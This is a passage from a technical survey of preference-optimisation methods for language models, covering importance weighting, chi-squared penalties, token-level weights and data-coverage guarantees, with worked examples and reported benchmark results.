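The chi-squared divergence can also go directly into DPO's derivation. Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), which Nguyen and colleagues credit to Huang and colleagues (2025), combines it with the KL penalty:

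$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\tfrac\beta2\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Let $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability. Setting the derivative to zero gives $r=\beta(\log z+z)$ plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels within a pair, as in DPO, so the only change to the DPO loss is that $\log z+z$ replaces $\log z$.

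With the extra $z$, a large increase in probability requires a much higher reward. Suppose one response keeps its reference probability and another has a reward higher by $10\beta$. Under the KL penalty alone, the best policy multiplies the second response's probability by about 22,000. With the chi-squared term, the factor is 8.8.

The new loss also changes when both responses' probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. For the current policy in the cat example, $z$ is 3 for Misty and 0.75 for Ash, so the difference in $\log z+z$ is 3.64. Dividing both probabilities by ten reduces this difference to 1.61, while DPO's margin stays at 1.39. One comparison still can't determine both probabilities, and with unanimous labels the rejected response's probability can still fall to zero.

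The extra term has little effect on responses that have become much less probable than under the reference, because $z$ is then close to zero. This often happens to chosen responses during DPO training. The probability they lose may go to texts outside the dataset, for which the loss never evaluates $z$.

Nguyen and colleagues compared χPO with DPO plus a supervised term, using Llama-3.2-3B. On Reddit summaries with a weak penalty, $\beta=0.01$, χPO was the only earlier method whose model didn't get worse as it moved further from the reference. Adding the supervised term to DPO didn't prevent the decline. The other tests used Anthropic's dialogue data and two instruction-following benchmarks, with $\beta=0.05$.

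| Method | Dialogue, win rate judged by GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |

Plain DPO scored higher on dialogue and MT-Bench, and χPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2. The dialogue differences of about four points exceed the variation between three training runs, but the paper doesn't report this variation for the two benchmarks. All the methods used the same $\beta$, which restrains a model more under χPO than under DPO, so the comparison can't show which method would do best if $\beta$ were tuned separately for each.

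## Importance weights on whole responses and on tokens

DPO's implicit penalty matches the KL penalty only on responses from the current policy. Importance weights can in principle correct this mismatch by reweighting old pairs to match how often the current policy would generate them. In practice, though, the weight on a long response is a product of hundreds of per-token ratios, so a few examples soon dominate the average. Each method in this section either works around this problem or uses weights for another purpose.

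### Weighting each pair in DPO

Nguyen and colleagues start from online DPO, in which the current policy writes both responses to a prompt and a judge labels them afterwards:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{online}}(\theta)=-\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;(y_w,y_l)\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m_\theta)\big]$$

The policy writes the two responses independently, so the probability of a pair is the product of their probabilities. The judge gives the same verdicts whoever wrote the texts, so the labels don't affect the correction. If the reference policy wrote the pairs in the dataset, multiplying each pair's loss by

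$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

turns the average over old pairs into the online average. The method is importance-sampled DPO, or IS-DPO. For the cat names, with the same reference and current policies as before, the weights are:

| Pair | Frequency under reference | Weight | Frequency under current policy |
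|---|---|---|---|
| Misty and Ash | 8% | 2.25 | 18% |
| Misty and Pepper | 24% | 1.25 | 30% |
| Ash and Pepper | 24% | 0.31 | 7.5% |

(The remaining pairs consist of two identical responses.)

Like any reweighting of pairs, these weights change DPO's solution only if the policy can't fit every preference exactly, but they always affect the course of training.

The log-weight $\log w$ is the sum of the two log-ratios, whereas the DPO loss depends only on their difference, the margin $m_\theta$. If the probabilities of both responses fall tenfold, the margin stays the same but the weight drops to a hundredth of its value, so the pair has almost no further influence on training.

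### The cap and the gradient

Untruncated weights can become very large, so Nguyen and colleagues limit them with a constant $\epsilon$. The formula printed in the paper is $\max(w,\epsilon)$, which is almost certainly a slip for $\min(w,\epsilon)$. The printed version sets a floor instead of a cap. At the best value in their tests, $\log\epsilon=1$ (or $\epsilon\approx2.7$ if the logarithm is natural), it would raise the weight of a pair that the current policy would almost never write to 2.7 and leave a weight of 1,000 unchanged. But Nguyen and colleagues describe clipping the ratio to a maximum value in the abstract, and they warn in their discussion of the test that a large $\epsilon$ lets a few samples dominate. Both descriptions fit a cap.

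It also matters whether training differentiates the weight, which contains $\pi_\theta$. Write $\ell=-\log\sigma(\beta m_\theta)$ for the loss on a pair. Then

$$\nabla(w\,\ell)=w\,\nabla\ell+w\,\ell\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

The loss is positive, so the second term makes gradient descent lower the probability of both responses. For Misty and Ash at $\beta=0.5$, the first term raises the probability of the chosen response with strength 0.38, and the second lowers it with strength 0.91, so the step would make the response that the judge preferred less likely. On a finite dataset, training can also bring the weighted loss close to zero simply by making every recorded response improbable.

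The theorem in the paper treats the weight $w$ as a constant when taking the gradient, so the squared term in DPO's expansion has the same gradient as the KL penalty, up to a constant factor. If training also differentiates $w$, the squared term becomes the variance of the log-ratio over the policy's own responses. This variance is zero for a policy that always answers "Try Misty", even though its KL divergence from the reference is 1.61. The match with the KL penalty therefore requires holding $w$ constant, which the printed loss doesn't specify.

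### Who wrote the responses

The denominator of $w$ is the reference policy's probability, but importance sampling requires the behaviour policy's probability. These are the same only if the reference policy generated the response pairs.

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the reference on the chosen responses in the Anthropic dialogue data (HH). This makes the reference resemble the unknown source of those responses, but it was never trained on the rejected ones. The mismatch is clearer for their other dataset, UltraFeedback. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes the UltraFeedback pairs as samples from models such as GPT-4 and Llama-2, which are very different from a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B.

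Suppose the older model wrote the cat names, so that the correct weights for the individual responses are 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The pair Misty and Ash and the pair Misty and Pepper should then each have a weight of 1.5, but IS-DPO gives them 2.25 and 1.25 respectively. In this case, its weight measures how far the policy has moved on a pair since training began, so every pair starts with a weight of 1, however much the older model differed from the policy.

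In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the behaviour policy may be unknown or a mixture of several models. When no suitable model is available, they estimate the policy by fine-tuning a model on the dataset's responses, which requires an extra training run and adds its own error.

### How length uses up the data

Even with the right denominator, a few samples may carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size expresses the loss as a number of equally weighted samples. As a fraction of the original sample it is

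$$\frac{(\mathbb E[w])^2}{\mathbb E[w^2]}$$

Suppose the tokens' log-ratios are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, meaning that training has typically changed a token's probability by about 10%. Over $T$ tokens, their variances add to $s^2=0.01\,T$. Importance weights must average 1, so the mean of $\log w$ is $-s^2/2$ and the mean of $w^2$ is $e^{s^2}$. The effective fraction is therefore $e^{-s^2}$ for one response and $e^{-2s^2}$ for a pair of equally long responses.

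| Tokens per response | Effective share, single responses | Effective share, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 37% |
| 100 | 37% | 14% |
| 200 | 14% | 1.8% |
| 400 | 1.8% | 0.03% |

At 400 tokens, 10,000 pairs have an effective sample size of about three. The median pair has a weight of 0.018, and very rare pairs with huge weights bring the average up to 1. Real log-ratios are neither independent nor normally distributed. The probabilities of many tokens barely change, while those of a few change a lot. If the probabilities of neighbouring tokens tend to shift in the same direction, the effective sample size falls faster with length than the table shows.

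### What truncation gives up

Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier by giving too little weight to responses that the current policy has come to favour. In the three-response example from the first section, the weights were 1/3, 1 and 5, and the true average reward was 3.8. A cap of 2 lowers the estimate to 0.6×⅓×1 + 0.3×1×2 + 0.1×2×6 = 2.0. Dividing by the total remaining weight of 0.7 raises it to 2.9, which is still too low. More data won't remove this bias, because it comes from the cap.

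For pairs of 400-token responses, capping the weights at 2.7 raises the effective share from 0.03% to about 14% but lowers the average weight from 1 to 0.25. Pairs with weights above the cap would make up about 86% of what the current policy generates, but they receive only 42% of the truncated weight. The estimate therefore reflects a mixture of old and new behaviour in proportions set by the cap.

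### IS-DPO on Llama-3.2-3B

On the HH dialogues, IS-DPO's responses beat the chosen responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. When a separately trained reward model judged the responses, the win rates were 84.6% for IS-DPO and 81.8% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions, IS-DPO scored 6.33% and DPO 5.81%, but the chi-squared method from the previous section scored higher than both, at 6.85%. On MT-Bench, IS-DPO scored 5.44 and DPO 5.39.

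These margins are small. The gap on AlpacaEval is about four of the 805 instructions. The dialogue evaluation used 256 prompts with one response each, so the choice of prompts alone gives each win rate a standard error of nearly three percentage points. The reported variation of less than one point covers only the three training seeds. The paper labels the dialogue judge GPT-4, but its appendix names the cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

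The summarisation experiment gives better evidence about over-optimisation, in which a model gets worse as it moves away from the reference. The same reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, labelled the pairs and judged the results. At $\beta=0.01$, most of the other methods peaked after 30 to 40% of the training data and then declined, while IS-DPO kept improving or levelled off over two epochs. IS-DPO also achieved higher win rates for a given divergence from the reference, so its gains went beyond those of stopping DPO early.

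Nguyen and colleagues explain the levelling off as a form of early stopping. The average ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on the recorded responses fell during training, so fewer and fewer pairs contributed to the updates. They argue that weighting prevents updates outside the region that the reference covers, where the data has no labels.

The same observation is evidence against treating the method as a simulation of online DPO. True importance ratios always average 1 over the behaviour policy's responses. A falling average means that the dataset lacks the responses that the policy now tends to produce, or that the data didn't come from the reference. Training levelled off at a KL divergence of about 30. At that distance, a response from the trained policy is typically around $10^{13}$ times as probable under that policy as under the reference, and no dataset of ordinary size would contain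 many such responses. IS-DPO therefore seems to succeed more because it down-weights pairs once the policy has moved away from them than because it corrects accurately for the off-policy data.

### Weights without a denominator

Zhou and colleagues reach a similar weighting without needing to know which policy generated the data. They imagine sampling new pairs from the current policy and keeping only those that appear, with a label, in the dataset. Each recorded pair would then be kept with a frequency proportional to $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) multiplies the DPO loss by this product and blocks the gradient through it.

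The argument is sound for a dataset that lists each pair once. But if every prompt comes with a single pair, the weights only change how much each prompt counts, not the balance between different responses to a prompt.

Raw probabilities are also far too small and variable to use. Zhou and colleagues replace them with the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac1{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

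Suppose two 400-token responses have average token log-probabilities of −1.0 and −1.25. The first is $e^{100}$ times as probable as the second, but its length-normalised WPO weight is only 1.28 times as large. The weight favours responses with higher average token log-probabilities, without approximating how often the model would generate them.

It also favours prompts on which the model is confident. To counter this, the default version divides each token's probability by $\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2$, the expected probability of a token sampled at that point. After "Try", the current policy gives Misty 0.8 and Ash 0.2, so this sum is 0.68 and the adjusted values are 1.18 and 0.29. If the policy spread its probability evenly over 100 words, each would have an adjusted value of 1.

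With UltraFeedback pairs, Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.6% after DPO and 24.4% after WPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rates were 28.2% and 33.8%. These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of at most 1.4 points. MT-Bench scores hardly differed between the two methods. If the weights work by correcting for other models' text, they should help less when the pairs include the model's own samples. When Zhou and colleagues tested this mixed setting, WPO's gain over DPO shrank from 5.6 points to 1.6 on Llama, as expected, but rose from 3.8 to 4.1 on Mistral.

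### Correcting a preference model

Xu and colleagues combine a preference model with importance weights, which correct the model's errors. They estimate $p^*(\pi)$, the chance that a judge prefers a response from the current policy to one from the behaviour policy. IPO is also based on this quantity.

There are two simple ways to estimate it. One can ask a preference model $\hat g$ to compare newly sampled responses with recorded ones, which fails if the model is wrong. Or one can average half the importance weight of whichever response won each recorded comparison, which fails if the estimate of the behaviour policy is wrong. Their doubly robust estimator combines the two. Let $Z$ be 1 if the judge preferred $y_1$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\rho(y)$ be the importance weight of a response. The estimate is the average over the dataset of

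$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,y_a)\big]+\frac12\big(\rho(y_1)-\rho(y_2)\big)\big(Z-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big)$$

Wrong weights do not bias the estimate if $\hat g$ is right, because the errors $Z-\hat g$ then average to zero for every pair. If the weights are right, the second part removes any error that $\hat g$ introduces into the first.

In the cat-name example, suppose the reference is the behaviour policy and two thirds of judges prefer Misty to either alternative, with Ash and Pepper tied. The current policy's true chance of winning is then 0.567. If the preference model predicts 50% for every pair, the first part is 0.5, and with correct weights the second part averages 0.067, which brings the total to 0.567. If the preference model is perfect, the first part is already 0.567 and the second averages zero, even if every weight is wrong.

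*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) traces this principle to methods for estimating treatment effects, where researchers also infer what would have happened under a choice nobody made. The guarantee requires at least one of the two components to be correct. In practice, Xu and colleagues clip the weights, so the correction is incomplete and the estimator relies more on the preference model.

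Each term contains one response's ratio instead of the product of two. Under the assumptions above, the effective sample size for 400-token responses would be 1.8% of the data, compared with 0.03% for IS-DPO. However, the first part requires fresh responses from the policy throughout training, so the method needs fewer human labels but no less generation. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimator has the smallest asymptotic error among a broad class of estimators when both components are correct, and report that the method outperforms existing algorithms.

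### Different limits for good and bad responses

An IS-DPO weight covers both responses in a pair. If the rejected response has become a hundred times less probable, the weight suppresses the whole pair, including the push that would make the chosen response more likely. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), from Le Roux and colleagues, avoids this by weighting each response separately according to the sign of its reward. With $\rho=\pi/\mu$ for the whole response, TOPR and its relatives multiply $r\,\nabla\log\pi$ by these factors:

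| Update | Positive reward | Negative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive REINFORCE | 1 | 1 |
| Supervised learning on good responses | 1 | 0 |
| Importance sampling | $\rho$ | $\rho$ |
| Truncated importance sampling | $\min(\rho,1)$ | $\min(\rho,1)$ |
| TOPR | 1 | $\min(\rho,1)$ |

For bad responses, the factor shrinks as the response becomes improbable, so training stops pushing its probability down. Le Roux and colleagues prove that any positive lower limit on this factor would leave the objective without an upper bound, the flaw that makes naive REINFORCE fail. For good responses, TOPR keeps the factor at 1. Importance sampling would give a good response that has fallen to 1% of its old probability a factor of only 0.01, just when it most needs reinforcement.

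The asymmetry suits rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. It is less suitable when all rewards are positive but unequal, because TOPR then reduces to the unweighted update, which made the policy worse in the three-response example.

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on GSM8K by sampling 16 solutions to each training problem from Llama 3 8B and training on them for one pass, without a KL penalty. The data became more out of date with every update. TOPR reached the highest test accuracy of the four methods in the main comparison, which the paper presents as curves. DPO, trained on up to 16 pairs of solutions per problem, worked well on the old data, but its final accuracy was well below TOPR's. PPO made little progress because most ratios soon left the range in which it can learn. By the end, most of naive REINFORCE's answers were malformed, which explains the fall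 in accuracy mentioned in the first section.

Ordinary importance sampling, which lacks TOPR's truncation, performed as well as TOPR in the default set-up, but only because that set-up also limited the size of each gradient step. The average gradient grew steadily as the policy moved away from the data. When Le Roux and colleagues loosened the limit a hundredfold and made 60% of the training solutions incorrect, importance sampling left the model worse than before training, with 31% of its solutions malformed or otherwise bad, up from 12%. TOPR also did worse than in the default set-up, but it still improved on the original model.

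Keeping the factor at 1 for good responses helped mainly when correct solutions were scarce. When they were plentiful, truncated importance sampling did as well as TOPR, and its best run was slightly better.

### Correcting only the text so far

A token's update doesn't need a weight for the words that come after it. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, show that the exact weight for token $t$ is the product of the ratios up to and including that token:

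$$\rho_{1:t}=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\rho_i,\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\mu(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

For "Misty" after "Try", this is 3, the full correction from the earlier token-level example, whereas PPO and GRPO would use only the token's own ratio, 2.

The exact weight is manageable early in a response and hopeless late in it. Under the earlier assumptions, the effective share is 90% at the tenth token and 1.8% at the 400th. Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens, where it would be $e^{-100}$. Lei and colleagues therefore replace the product of the earlier ratios with the smallest of them:

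$$\rho_{1:t}\approx\rho_t\cdot\min_{i<t}\rho_i$$

This surrogate, called MinPRO, becomes small after a single word that the current policy would almost never write. If one earlier ratio is 0.01 and the others are 1, both the exact weight and the surrogate are 0.01. However, the surrogate barely changes when the policy drifts gradually. After 400 ratios of 0.99, the exact weight is 0.018 and the surrogate is 0.98. The surrogate also rarely raises the weight of a text that has become more likely under the current policy, since one low ratio is enough to reduce it.

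MinPRO also approximates the advantages. The exact gradient uses each token's advantage under the current policy, but MinPRO, like GRPO, estimates it from the scores of the old policy's responses.

Lei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics. They report that MinPRO gave steadier training and higher peak benchmark performance than four competing methods, including GRPO. In their diagnostic experiment, a two-step delay between generating responses and training on them lowered GRPO's reward and made it oscillate. CISPO, which caps token ratios without discarding tokens, collapsed both with and without the delay, so missing prefix weights cannot explain all the instability. The rewards came from checking final answers, and nobody appears to have combined the surrogate with preference pairs.

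### Weights that mark important tokens

A weight that corrects for sampling must equal 1 when the current policy generated the data, and it must change as the current policy moves away from the one that generated the data. Several methods for preference pairs use token weights that lack this property. These weights are meant to identify which words in a response deserve credit or blame.

The terminology can mislead here. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, call their method token-level importance sampling, and it does involve a change of distribution. But the target is an ideal dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward $R^*$ in every context, not the output of the current policy. They prove that such a dataset would have to divide the real frequency of each token by

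$$w_t=k\,e^{\mu\,r_t}$$

where $r_t$ is the token's reward and $\mu$ is now a number, not a policy. In the resulting loss, $w_t$ multiplies each token's log-ratio, with an added term for token-level KL divergences like the one in TDPO.

Liu and colleagues can't observe $r_t$ directly, so they estimate it as the token's log-probability under a model biased towards good responses minus its log-probability under a model biased towards bad ones. They limit the estimate to a fixed range. The best pair of models came from training one with DPO on the normal labels and the other with DPO on reversed labels. $\mu$ is positive for chosen responses, so high-reward tokens get more weight, and negative for rejected responses.

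In the theorem, $k$ and $\mu$ vary with the context so that every context has the same average reward, $R^*$. In practice they are constants, so the averages can still differ. For example, if one context has two equally frequent tokens with rewards 1 and 0, and in another the reward is always 1, then with $\mu=1$ the reweighted averages are 0.27 and 1, further apart than the original 0.5 and 1. The weights may still be a sensible guide to which tokens matter, but the importance-sampling argument doesn't show that they are.

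Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, aim their weights at wrong labels. They rank the probabilities of all the tokens in a batch and compare the token at each position in the chosen response with the one at the same position in the rejected response. If $F_{w,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ are the two ranks, from 0 to 1, the weight is

$$w_t=\gamma\,e^{-\rho\,(F_{l,t}-F_{w,t})}$$

A position gets less weight when the model assigns the rejected token a much higher probability than the chosen one, because the label may be wrong. The ranks are a proxy for the size of the token's gradient multiplied by the chance of a wrong label, which takes a lot of compute to calculate. The correlation between the two was 0.45. Matching by position is also crude, because the tokens at position 50 in two different answers may be unrelated.

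With 30% of labels flipped in AlpacaFarm, an instruction dataset, PORT raised Llama-2-7B's win rate from 56.8% with DPO to 67.6%. On Qwen3-4B, it raised the win rate from 46.3% to 53.6%, while a method that filters the data scored 53.8%. Some of the gain may come from a larger effective $\beta$, which makes DPO less prone to memorising wrong labels. The chosen settings, $\gamma=1.5$ and $\rho=0.3$, keep every weight between 1.11 and 2.02, so PORT multiplies all the log-ratios by about 1.5, which has the same effect as raising $\beta$ by half.

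Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, address the fact that rejected responses contain plenty of good text. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem may include ten correct steps, and DPO makes all of them less probable. For each rejected token, they compare the gradient that would raise its probability with the gradient that would raise the chosen response's, and with the average of such gradients over the dataset. The larger of the two dot products is the token's score $s_t$, and its weight is

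$$w_t=\sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

A high score means penalising the token would also damage the chosen response, so the token gets a lower weight. These weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73, while chosen tokens keep a weight of 1. Computing the weights takes about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run. They stay fixed during training, so they do not adjust as the policy changes.

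Dutulescu and colleagues compared the token-weighting methods on Olmo 3 7B, using about 209,000 preference pairs and 11 benchmarks. The average score was 41.0 for DPO, 41.3 for TIS-DPO and 42.0 for GAW-PO. Two benchmarks, one of reasoning and one of coding, accounted for nearly three quarters of GAW-PO's net gain over DPO. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GAW-PO scored 3.5 points lower than DPO.

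The difference was much larger with a weak penalty. DPO did best at $\beta=0.02$ and lost almost all its ability at 0.002, where GAW-PO reached its highest average, 47.8. The lower weights on rejected tokens may contribute to this, because they make GAW-PO's margin, unlike DPO's, shrink when both responses become less probable by the same factor, which raises the loss. Uniform weights with the same average would have a similar effect, but Dutulescu and colleagues found that they did worse than the gradient-based ones, so the choice of tokens also matters.

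## How the source of the data changes the result

Without importance weights, a method needs a loss whose optimum is the same whichever policy generated the data. This requires more coverage than real datasets have, so the source of the responses affects both the theoretical guarantees and the quality of the trained model's responses.

### What a dataset has to cover

Theorists distinguish two levels of coverage. All-policy coverage requires the data to represent the responses of every policy that training could select. Single-policy coverage requires this for only one policy, usually the one the learner is meant to match.

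Suppose the older model in the cat-name example, which generated the data, also writes a line of nonsense once in a thousand responses. The table compares two policies with this model.

| Response | Older model | Good policy | Bad policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try Misty | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Try Ash | 0.300 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Maybe Pepper | 0.499 | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| Nonsense | 0.001 | 0 | 0.500 |
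| Chi-squared divergence from older model | 0 | 0.58 | 249 |

The effective sample size from the previous section is the number of recorded responses multiplied by $1/(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence. A thousand recorded responses give an effective sample size of about 630 for evaluating the good policy and about 4 for the bad one. The dataset therefore has single-policy coverage for the good policy, but it lacks all-policy coverage if training could also select the bad policy.

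Poor coverage of a bad policy matters because the learner has to rule that policy out. If a dataset of a thousand responses contains only about one line of nonsense, and a judge mistakenly gives it a high score, a policy that produces nonsense may look like the best one.

### Guarantees for learning from old responses

Cao and colleagues prove a guarantee for each level of coverage. They assume numerical rewards, with several responses from the behaviour policy $\mu$ to each of $n$ prompts. Their first result, Theorem 3, concerns the policy $\hat\pi$ that minimises the variance of the penalised return on this data. Except with a small probability $\zeta$, this policy satisfies

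$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le k\,(H+B)\left[\frac{1+C}{n}\,\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\zeta}\right]^{1/2},\qquad C=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}C_\pi,\qquad C_\pi=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\chi^2\big(d_t^\pi\,\|\,d_t^\mu\big)$$

The left-hand side is the regret, or how far the trained policy falls short of the best one on the KL-penalised objective. On the right, $k$ is a constant, $H$ is the number of tokens, and $B$ bounds the size of $\beta$ times the log-ratio. Each token has a reward between 0 and 1. $\Pi$ is the set of policies that training can select from, and $d_t^\pi$ is the distribution, under $\pi$, of the text so far and the next token at position $t$. The worse the data covers $\pi$, the larger $C_\pi$ is.

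The coverage constant $C$ depends on the worst-covered policy in the set. If we treat each cat name as a single action, adding the bad policy to a set that contains only the good one raises $C$ from 0.58 to 249. The same guarantee then requires about 160 times as many prompts, although the best policy hasn't changed.

The proof needs coverage to relate the regret to the variance loss. As derived earlier, the regret equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\hat\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is an average over the trained policy's responses, whereas the variance loss is an average over the behaviour policy's responses. Moving from one average to the other introduces the factor $1+C$. Because the optimal policy has a variance of exactly zero on any dataset, the true variance of the policy that training selects shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Taking the square root gives a regret proportional to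 $1/\sqrt n$.

Theorem 5 applies when the baseline includes the pessimistic shift described earlier, which adds a supervised term. For any comparison policy $\pi$ that meets mild conditions,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{k}{\sqrt n}\left(C_\pi+(H+B)^2\log\frac{N(\Pi,1/n)}{\zeta}\right)$$

Here $N(\Pi,1/n)$ is the number of policies needed to approximate every member of $\Pi$ to within $1/n$ in log-probability, and the constant $k$ may differ from the one in Theorem 3. The coverage term $C_\pi$ involves only the comparison policy. For the good policy in the example, that term is 0.58, whether or not the bad policy is in the set.

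This guarantee has a looser bound, with $(H+B)^2$ in place of $H+B$. For 400-token responses, $H^2/\sqrt n$ exceeds 400, the largest possible total reward, until there are 160,000 prompts. The bounds therefore show how the shortfall depends on coverage, but they can't predict its size for a real language model. Both bounds assume that $\Pi$ contains the optimal policy.

### Why losses on pairs need broader coverage

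*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and IPO need global coverage to converge to the optimal policy. Global coverage means that the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is at most a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ for every policy and every response. The proof assumes that the response pairs are sampled from the reference policy and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards.

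No language model comes close to meeting this condition if it is taken literally. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token responses, so the reference model must give at least one of them a probability of about $10^{-470}$ or less. A policy that always writes that response makes $C_{\text{glo}}$ at least about $10^{470}$. The condition is realistic only when it is restricted to a much smaller set of policies.

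Methods that sample from the current policy need only local coverage, which bounds the ratio of policy to reference probabilities for policies whose reverse KL divergence from the reference is below some value $\varepsilon$. A KL penalty calculated on fresh samples keeps the policy inside that region, so the data doesn't need to cover policies outside it.

Suppose the reference gives the nonsense line a probability of 0.001 and no recorded pair contains it. A policy that writes nonsense 90% of the time and otherwise keeps the best policy's proportions of Misty, Ash and Pepper has the same DPO loss as the best policy, because every recorded margin is the same. Its reverse KL divergence is 5.9, so at $\beta=0.5$ the penalty is about 3, while no name has a reward above 0.69. An online method would reveal the problem immediately because nine in ten samples would be nonsense.

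Local coverage is also a substantive assumption. Song and colleagues calculate that the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference can be as large as about $e^{\varepsilon/\pi(y\mid x)}$. If $\varepsilon=1$ and the policy produces a response 10% of the time, that response can be about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference, and the reference responses used to train a reward model may include nothing like it.

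"The Importance of Online Data" (Song et al., 2024) introduces Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which combines the DPO loss on existing preference pairs with a KL penalty on fresh samples from the model being trained. The fresh samples don't need labels, because the penalty depends only on their probabilities. The paper reports that HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO and a lower KL divergence from the reference model on Reddit summaries, and that it also beat DPO on general chat benchmarks.

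### Online and offline training from the same labels

The theory shows that offline training can fail where online training would not, but not how often this happens. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two, minimising the IPO loss in both cases. The offline version used a fixed dataset of pairs. In the online version, the current policy generated both responses and a preference model labelled them.

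The preference model was trained on the same pairs as the offline version, so the online version used no additional human judgements. This makes the comparison more informative than most in reinforcement learning, where an online learner usually receives true rewards that an offline learner does not. A separate "golden" preference model compared the trained policies with a fixed baseline.

Tang and colleagues plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, which they treated as a budget. On all four tasks, the win rate rose and then fell from over-optimisation as the policy moved further from that model. The online version generally had a higher win rate at a given divergence, and its peak was higher on every task. The gap between the peaks was larger for summarisation and helpful dialogue than for harmless dialogue and Chatbot Arena conversations. The comparison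 if anything favoured the offline version, because its results came from a sweep of hyperparameters while the online version used a single setting.

They then tested five possible explanations:

- **More varied responses.** Differences in the coverage of the dataset did not convincingly explain the gap.
- **Poor responses in the offline data.** Differences in absolute quality did not explain it either.
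- **Weaker classification.** Offline policies were in fact better than online policies at picking the preferred response from a pair, but they wrote worse responses.
- **The pairwise loss.** The gap persisted with a loss that does not contrast two responses.
- **Model size.** Larger policies did not remove the gap.

The result on classification matches the distinction drawn earlier between ranking given responses and writing good ones. The result on coverage does not contradict the theorem by Song and colleagues, because a varied dataset can still contain few responses like those that the current policy writes. Offline training did improve when a policy close to the starting model generated the dataset, a setup that imitates the first stage of online training.

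These experiments are more than two years old, and Tang and colleagues note that the models were not state-of-the-art even then. In the more recent Llama-3.2-3B runs described earlier, most offline methods peaked partway through training and then declined.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion from a simulation with 100 possible responses. When they drew pairs uniformly, DPO's updates peaked outside the range between the model's most likely response and the best one. When they drew pairs from the model's own distribution, DPO's updates resembled those of a PPO-like rule.

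Ma and colleagues trace DPO's weaknesses to an imbalance in its gradient. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected response's probability is larger than that for the chosen response by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, which is 4 for Misty and Ash under the current policy. But this imbalance depends on taking the derivative with respect to probability. If each response has its own score, a DPO step raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, as they prove in Theorem 1. The simulation is therefore better evidence about the mismatch between data and model than about the imbalance.

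### Why chosen responses can become less likely

One symptom of training on old pairs is that the chosen response often becomes less probable. The forward-KL identity given earlier explains a fall in the average over the reference's responses. A single gradient step explains how it can happen within a pair. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w-g_l$, so, apart from a shared positive factor, the log-probabilities change by

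$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)=\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)=g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2$$

The margin changes by $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. The chosen response still loses probability if $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. Similar texts tend to have similar gradients, because the changes that raise the probability of one also raise the probability of the other.

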